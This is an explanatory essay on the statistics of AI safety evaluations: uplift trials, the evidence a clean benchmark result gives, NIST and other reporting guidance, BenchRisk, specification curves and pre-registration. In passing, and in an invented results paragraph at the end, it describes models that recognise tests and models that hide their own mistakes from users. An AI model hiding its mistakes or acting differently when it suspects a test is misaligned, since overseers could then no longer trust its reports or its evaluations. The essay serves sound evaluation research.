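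He was right that the correction made a real effect hard to detect. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students. If the correction covered all 50 combinations, it lowered the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%. With 25 people per group, a true difference would then have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 0.7 at the 5% threshold.

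Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A claim that GPT-4 helps with one particular task needs a correction if the researchers tested every task and picked that one out, but a claim about overall accuracy does not, provided they chose it as the main outcome before seeing the data. OpenAI also measured completeness, innovation, time and difficulty, so total accuracy was one of several possible headline results. The footnote gives no p-value, so readers cannot tell whether the total accuracy result would have remained statistically significant after a milder correction for those five measures.

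Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the tasks were like separate coin flips. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it could have come out ahead on every one. He also pointed out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five people succeeded in total, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

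OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply, but it had conceded part of the point in its original report. It wrote that standard methods aim to limit false positives, while in a risk assessment a false negative may do much more harm. It also wrote that the study could detect only very large effects, and that nobody knew how large an increase would be dangerous.

Walsh (2024) noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Walsh also described a similar null result from a study by RAND, a research organization, in which teams planned attacks with or without a chatbot. One extra team with more experience of language models scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams, so differences between teams may have mattered more than access to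 a model.

Later research has not settled what GPT-4 could do, because it tested better models. The large gains on digital tasks make Marcus's concern about access to information look justified for those models. Hong and colleagues adopted much of the design he asked for, with more participants and a single registered main test, but they tested novices, and Marcus was mainly worried about experts. The larger gain for experts in OpenAI's study is hard to interpret, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

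### How much a clean result proves

Developers also report null results from benchmarks, for instance that a model gave no harmful response to a set of dangerous requests. Kaur calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind, using the likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(result if the harm rate is high)/P(result if the harm rate is low)

The new odds that the rate is high are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio far below 1 is strong evidence for the low rate. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit changes the odds by a factor of two.

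Suppose the high rate is p and the low rate is half of that. The probability of no harmful responses to n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ at the high rate and (1 − p/2)ⁿ at the low rate, so

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and a high rate of 1%, Λ is 0.073, or 3.8 bits of evidence. Someone who began with even odds should now give the high rate a probability of about 7%. If the high rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, or 0.4 bits, and the probability only falls to 44%. The table also shows what the same person should conclude from one harmful response in 520.

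| High rate compared with half that rate | Probability of the high rate after no harmful responses | After one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

In the top two rows, seeing only one harmful response favours the lower rate, because the evaluators would expect about five at a rate of 1%.

These probabilities only compare two possible rates. A clean result that favours 0.5% over 1% does not mean that 0.5% is acceptable, and a rate below both might fit the result even better.

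Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that any one result could shift the odds, given the number of trials evaluators can run. A benchmark reaches this ceiling for evidence of safety when no response is harmful. With at most 100,000 prompts, even that result cannot halve the odds of the high rate of harmful responses if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that biological misuse is that rare, but argues that developers would need other kinds of evidence if it were.

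The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator then needs Λ to be 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts if the high rate is 1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

The likelihood ratio can also be applied to the laboratory trial. If each hypothesis gets the baseline success rate that fits it best, the result of four successes against five is about 2.6 times as probable if the models had no effect as if they doubled the success rate. Someone who began with even odds between the two should still give a doubling a probability of about 28%. (This uses only the primary outcome, so it differs from the pooled estimate.)

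### Independence and better tests

Kaur's formula assumes independent prompts, so it overstates the evidence from a clean result when the prompts are clustered. If the 520 prompts come from 20 templates and the model responds the same way to every version of a template, the evidence at a 1% harm rate falls from 3.8 bits to 0.15 bits.

A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. By Kaur's measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of ordinary users' messages. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to compare them with.

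Adding prompts to a benchmark provides little extra evidence if each one is unlikely to reveal a dangerous model. Suppose a skilled tester's campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide the same amount of evidence.

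A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough if the campaign also succeeds against most acceptable ones. If it succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign would provide only 0.6 bits of evidence, and five independent ones would provide 2.9. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model they already know is dangerous. Even then, they may overestimate how much evidence a failed campaign provides if the new model recognises tests and the control does not.

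The choice of outcome also affects how easily a laboratory trial can detect a difference. When almost everyone fails, success rates look much the same whether or not the models help. Detecting a doubling of the odds of success with 80% power takes about 315 people per group if 6.6% of the internet group succeeds, but only about 105 if half of it does. Active Site reports success rates closer to 50% for individual tasks and their steps, which made differences easier to detect. But completing one task is less direct evidence that a person could complete the whole sequence.

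## What an evaluation report should contain

Hong and colleagues published their plan for the laboratory trial and listed their changes to it, so readers can tell the planned results from the unplanned ones. Kaur reviewed nine older developer reports and found far less detail. Official bodies and researchers have since proposed what evaluators should disclose. They largely agree that a report should describe the test's settings, uncertainty and limits, but disagree about how much to publish and how often to repeat a test.

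### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and voluntary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which goes through the practices one by one, NIST asks evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty, share the details of the evaluation and qualify their claims. NIST also suggests publishing results for individual items alongside the averages and, as an emerging practice, releasing transcripts.

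According to the draft, the usual analysis may leave out some sources of variation, such as prompt format. A correctly calculated interval can therefore still be too narrow for the claim, as Zhang's comparison of judge prompts showed.

The companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, more specifically recommends that evaluators should state whether they are estimating accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar ones, and disclose the assumptions behind the interval. NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a version of the θ − b formula that treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a common distribution. For the wider population, this model gave narrower intervals than averaging the scores. It requires extra assumptions, for instance about the shape of that distribution, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

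The same method separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The language models in NIST's study averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about logical validity. They were fairly consistent on each table question, but some table questions were much harder than others. Their results on a single logic question varied more. Repeated runs would therefore help an evaluator more on the logic questions than on the table questions, where adding questions would help most.

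When evaluators adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities, the model's score on the items they used for tuning will tend to be too high. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended that evaluators tune on one set of items and report the score on another set that they have not looked at. As a starting point, it suggested keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test.

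This makes the result less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. With a quarter as many questions, the margin would be about 11 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

Other advice from the Network is inexpensive to follow, because software can do most of the work. Evaluators should record the exact version of the model, the provider and the code, and keep full logs of both the model and the judge. They could use such logs to find out why Kimi K3 returned so many empty responses. The Network does not say which practices an evaluator with a small budget should prioritize.

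The Princeton researchers want NIST to require several runs per task, and use five themselves. They say the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Repeated runs can also distinguish an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks from one that fails unpredictably on any of them, though both average 70%. A developer can work on the first agent's known failures, but nobody can predict when the second will fail.

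On a fixed budget, repeating runs means testing fewer tasks, which widens the uncertainty interval for claims about similar tasks in general. A reasonable compromise would be to run most tasks once and repeat a random subset.

### BenchRisk

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, applied risk management to the benchmarks themselves. They read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision, and 196 measures that would reduce the risk. They turned the list into a score called BenchRisk.

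Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Its risk is the product of the two, and each mitigation cuts the severity, the likelihood or both by a fixed share. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it, a failure mode with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark gets 0.56 points for the reduction. The researchers add up the points in five categories and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

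| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 |

Longevity is how well a benchmark stays useful once developers know about it. Of the 26 benchmarks, only AILuminate and the private ARC-AGI scored above 28 on longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to the goals of academic researchers, who publish their test data so others can replicate the results.

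The scores depend on expert judgement. When five of the researchers rated BBQ separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, with a kappa of 0.53 (moderate agreement). Some of them also helped create three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, which scored highest. Later versions will let benchmark makers rate themselves without submitting evidence. Because the points are added together, many small mitigations can offset a serious unfixed flaw. The list of failure modes is therefore more useful than the score, and an evaluator could go through it and report which ones apply.

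### Ten recommendations for safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues drew ten recommendations from their review of 210 safety benchmarks. In the three about coverage, they advise test-makers to state which risks a benchmark leaves out, look for failures that nobody has listed yet, and treat known machine-learning problems, such as worse performance on data unlike the training data, as safety problems.

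Three more recommendations are about the size of a risk. Evaluators should report a result as an observed frequency instead of a probability, and combine it with estimates of how often the tested situation occurs in practice. They should justify any scale of severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Evaluators should also account for uncertainty, if necessary by adding a safety margin, as engineers do.

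The remaining four recommendations are about measurement. Test-makers should define the harm and say whose values the definition reflects. They should record the exact versions of the model, judge and prompts. They should also draw on real conversations and keep revising the test with the people it concerns.

The safety margin is hard to apply. Yu and colleagues treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. That is doubtful for a test full of prompts designed to provoke failures, because the model may fail much less often in ordinary use. Estimates of how common such prompts are would help, but developers hold most of the data. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that companies could adopt severity scales and margins as "compliance theater", and that thorough assessments could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups. Where a full assessment is not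 feasible, they suggest order-of-magnitude estimates.

The two groups disagree about openness. Yu and colleagues want exact records of the judge's instructions and scoring rules, and a way for outsiders to contribute to the test. McGregor and colleagues give points for keeping the judge secret, because a developer with a copy could filter out every response the judge would mark as unsafe. Outside researchers need access to find faults like those in SWE-bench Pro, but customers need a score that developers haven't trained towards.

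BenchRisk also differs from Yu and colleagues on breadth. A benchmark can improve its BenchRisk comprehensiveness score by claiming less, which takes one sentence in a report. Yu and colleagues want tests to reach risks that nobody has anticipated, and that takes a research programme.

| Practice | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Report an interval and the unit of analysis | Little, if evaluators keep the results for each item | Whether the test measures the right thing |
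| Keep unseen items for the final test | Fewer items and a wider interval | Whether the items resemble real use |
| Run each task several times | More computing, or fewer tasks | The effect of other prompts, judges and hosts |
| Check the judge against human labels | Experts' time | Cases on which the experts disagree |
| Publish items and transcripts | Contamination of later tests | Whether later scores are inflated |
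| Keep items private | Outsiders cannot look for errors | Whether the items are sound |
| Weight failures by how often the situation occurs | Access to data on real use | Rare events that the data do not contain |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* illustrates the first row with a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run. The benchmark's questions come from a tutorial website, and the best-scoring models are the ones trained on that site, which a narrower interval would not reveal.

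### How many ways are there to get a significant result?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt matters when researchers use an LLM to label text. An LLM judge does the same job, although the tasks in this study came from social science. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompt wordings, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

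For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 98.1% of the true effects, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68.3%, at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that a few paraphrases are enough to present virtually anything as significant. But these percentages come from choosing among models as well as wordings, so they would probably be lower with paraphrases alone.

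Trying 56 independent combinations at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 94% of the time, even if each combination were unbiased. The study's combinations were not independent, because they labelled the same texts, but systematic labelling errors can push the false positive rate for a single combination above 5%. The study's 94.4% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted an effect as absent if the reference labels gave a p-value above 0.05, which can also happen when there is a small real effect.

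Researchers who don't intend to cheat can also reach wrong conclusions. A reasonable configuration led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and for half of them with small models. The error rate approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk, so no prompt style is reliably safer, but rewording a prompt can still change a borderline result.

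Baumann and colleagues found that human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and LLM labels without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. That could make them a poor choice for a safety test, where missing a real increase in harm may be worse than a false positive. The researchers recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried.

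### Specification curves

A specification is one complete set of choices for an analysis. To draw a specification curve, evaluators list the choices they consider defensible, run the analysis with every combination, and plot the results from lowest to highest, with the choices that produced each result marked below it.

Suppose the evaluators have two judges, three wordings of the judge's instructions, two ways of treating empty responses and two ways of treating borderline cases. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. If the harmful-response rate ranges from 4% to 13%, and every value above 10% comes from the same judge, readers can see that whether the model exceeds a 10% limit depends on the choice of judge.

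The curve takes fairly little compute if all the choices can be applied to saved responses. Varying the temperature or the host means running the model again, which can multiply the compute the test needs.

The 24 results use the same responses, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 24 separate studies. When comparing two models, evaluators can test the whole curve by randomly swapping the models' labels within each scenario and redrawing the curve. They repeat this many times and count how often the redrawn curve is at least as extreme as the original.

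A specification curve cannot reveal an error that affects every specification, such as the faulty answer extraction in Gringras's study. The evaluators also decide which specifications count as defensible, so they could make a weak result look solid by adding ten minor variants of the one judge that supports it.

### Pre-registration

Evaluators who pre-register a test write down their questions and methods before they collect the data. The International Network calls pre-registration best practice. It also describes a more demanding version, in which evaluators review and approve a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model.

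The most useful things to register for a risk assessment are the main comparison, the rules for excluding runs and the score that would trigger extra safeguards. Registering that score would have addressed thezvi's complaint that Anthropic had not said what result would put Claude Mythos 5.2 in CB-2.

Pre-registration takes time, which is often short before a release. Evaluators also tend to discover bugs only after a test has started. They can still fix these bugs if they report the change and make it before they know which result it favours. A registered plan can still be bad, and a registration that stays inside a company does little for outsiders unless someone else holds a dated copy.

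### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) made a more limited commitment when it assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance so it could not choose them based on the results. It concluded that the model was about 8 months behind the leading American models. CAISI read DeepSeek's own results as putting the model level with American models about 2 months old.

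The table shows accuracy on CAISI's benchmarks for V4 and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that V4 matched on DeepSeek's figures.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96% to 97% | 92% to 95% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% |
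| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |

Most of the gap comes from the last three benchmarks. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally, so these three carry half the total weight of the nine in the table. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead on CAISI's combined scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high.

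CAISI fixed the suite in advance, so it cannot have added these three tests after seeing V4 do badly on them. The suite or its weighting could still have suited American models from the start. A specification curve that varies the weights would show how much the 8-month figure depends on them.

Another objection is that parts of the suite are private. CAISI built PortBench itself and has promised a fuller description, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks for faults or rerun the test, so DeepSeek has few ways to contest the result.

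Private tests are useful because developers can't train on them. V4 scored well on most public tests and worse on the held-out ones, as it would if the public tests were contaminated. But the private tests also measure different abilities, and V4 may be better at exam questions than at long software tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. It also trailed by 14 points on the hacking benchmark, which CAISI does not describe as held out, though CAISI estimated V4's score there from a subset of the tasks. Contamination therefore probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

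CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its set-up. This is good evidence that the model itself was running properly. It is weaker evidence about PortBench and the hacking test, for which CAISI ran the model as an agent with a scaffold and a token budget.

An independent auditor could inspect a random sample of the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or a neutral body could hold the data. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But CAISI is part of NIST, so that programme could not serve as an independent check on CAISI.

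### Checking only the unwelcome results

Evaluators can bias a result even when each of their checks is sound. Suppose a model's true rate of misbehaviour is at the company's limit, so that half of all tests would put it above the limit by chance. If the company repeats every test that the model fails and reports the second result, the model will pass 75% of the time. Audits that examine only failed tasks can bias the result in the same way.

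The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 may contain an example of selective follow-up. Anthropic used a survey of its own staff as evidence about whether the model could automate AI research, and asked follow-up questions about the answers. Follow-up questions are reasonable because people may disagree about what it means to replace a researcher, but it would be a problem if Anthropic asked them only of staff who thought the model could replace one.

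In an invented survey of 20 people, 4 say a model could replace a junior researcher and 16 say it could not. A quarter of each group misread the question and would change their answer if asked again. If the company follows up with everyone, one "yes" becomes a "no" and four "no" answers become "yes", which makes 7 "yes" answers. If it follows up only with the 4 who said "yes", the count drops to 3, which is further from the true count of 7 than the original 4 was, even though the one person who changed their answer had misread the question.

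Employees may read a follow-up question from their employer as a hint that their answer was wrong. To judge a survey that questions some employees again, readers need the original answers, the revised ones, and the rule for deciding whom to ask again. When critics recalculate only the results that make a model look safe, readers likewise need the original results, the recalculated ones, and the rule for choosing which to recalculate.

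Evaluators can avoid most of this by deciding on the checks before they see the results, or by applying them to a random sample. They can also look for bugs without knowing which model produced which transcript. If they check a surprising result more closely, they should say so and list the results that did not get the same scrutiny.

### A model results paragraph

Suppose a company tests whether its new model hides its own mistakes when it works as an office assistant. A summary might give the result like this:

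> The new model hid its mistakes in 9% of runs, compared with 15% for its predecessor.

The longer version below uses invented figures. Its intervals assume that ρ is 0.3 for both models and that their rates correlate at 0.6 across tasks.

> Each model attempted 60 separately written office tasks ten times, and every task led it to make a mistake that it could report or hide. The new model hid the mistake in 54 of 600 runs (9.0%) and its predecessor in 90 of 600 (15.0%). With runs clustered by task, the 95% interval for the new model is 4.5% to 13.5%, and the paired difference between the models is 6.0 points (1.4 to 10.6). Two unchanged repeats of the new model's test gave 8.2% and 9.5%, and regrading the saved responses moved its rate by at most 0.5 points. Both models ran on the company's own service with the same scaffold, default reasoning and production safeguards, and neither returned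 any empty responses. In 200 random runs from each model, two people who had not seen the judge's marks found 17 hidden mistakes for the new model and 31 for the old one, while the judge found 18 and 30. In control tasks with no mistake to hide, the judge wrongly flagged 2 of 1,200 runs. A model trained to hide mistakes did so in 71% of runs, so the tasks can bring out the behaviour. The new model mentioned being tested in 12% of runs and its predecessor in 11%. The evaluators registered the comparison before the first run, and the new model's rate was lower in all 24 specifications, by 3.9 to 7.2 points. These results support the claim that, in this configuration, the new model hides its mistakes less often than its predecessor on office tasks of this kind. They do not establish how often it hides mistakes in ordinary use, or how it would behave if it never suspected a test.
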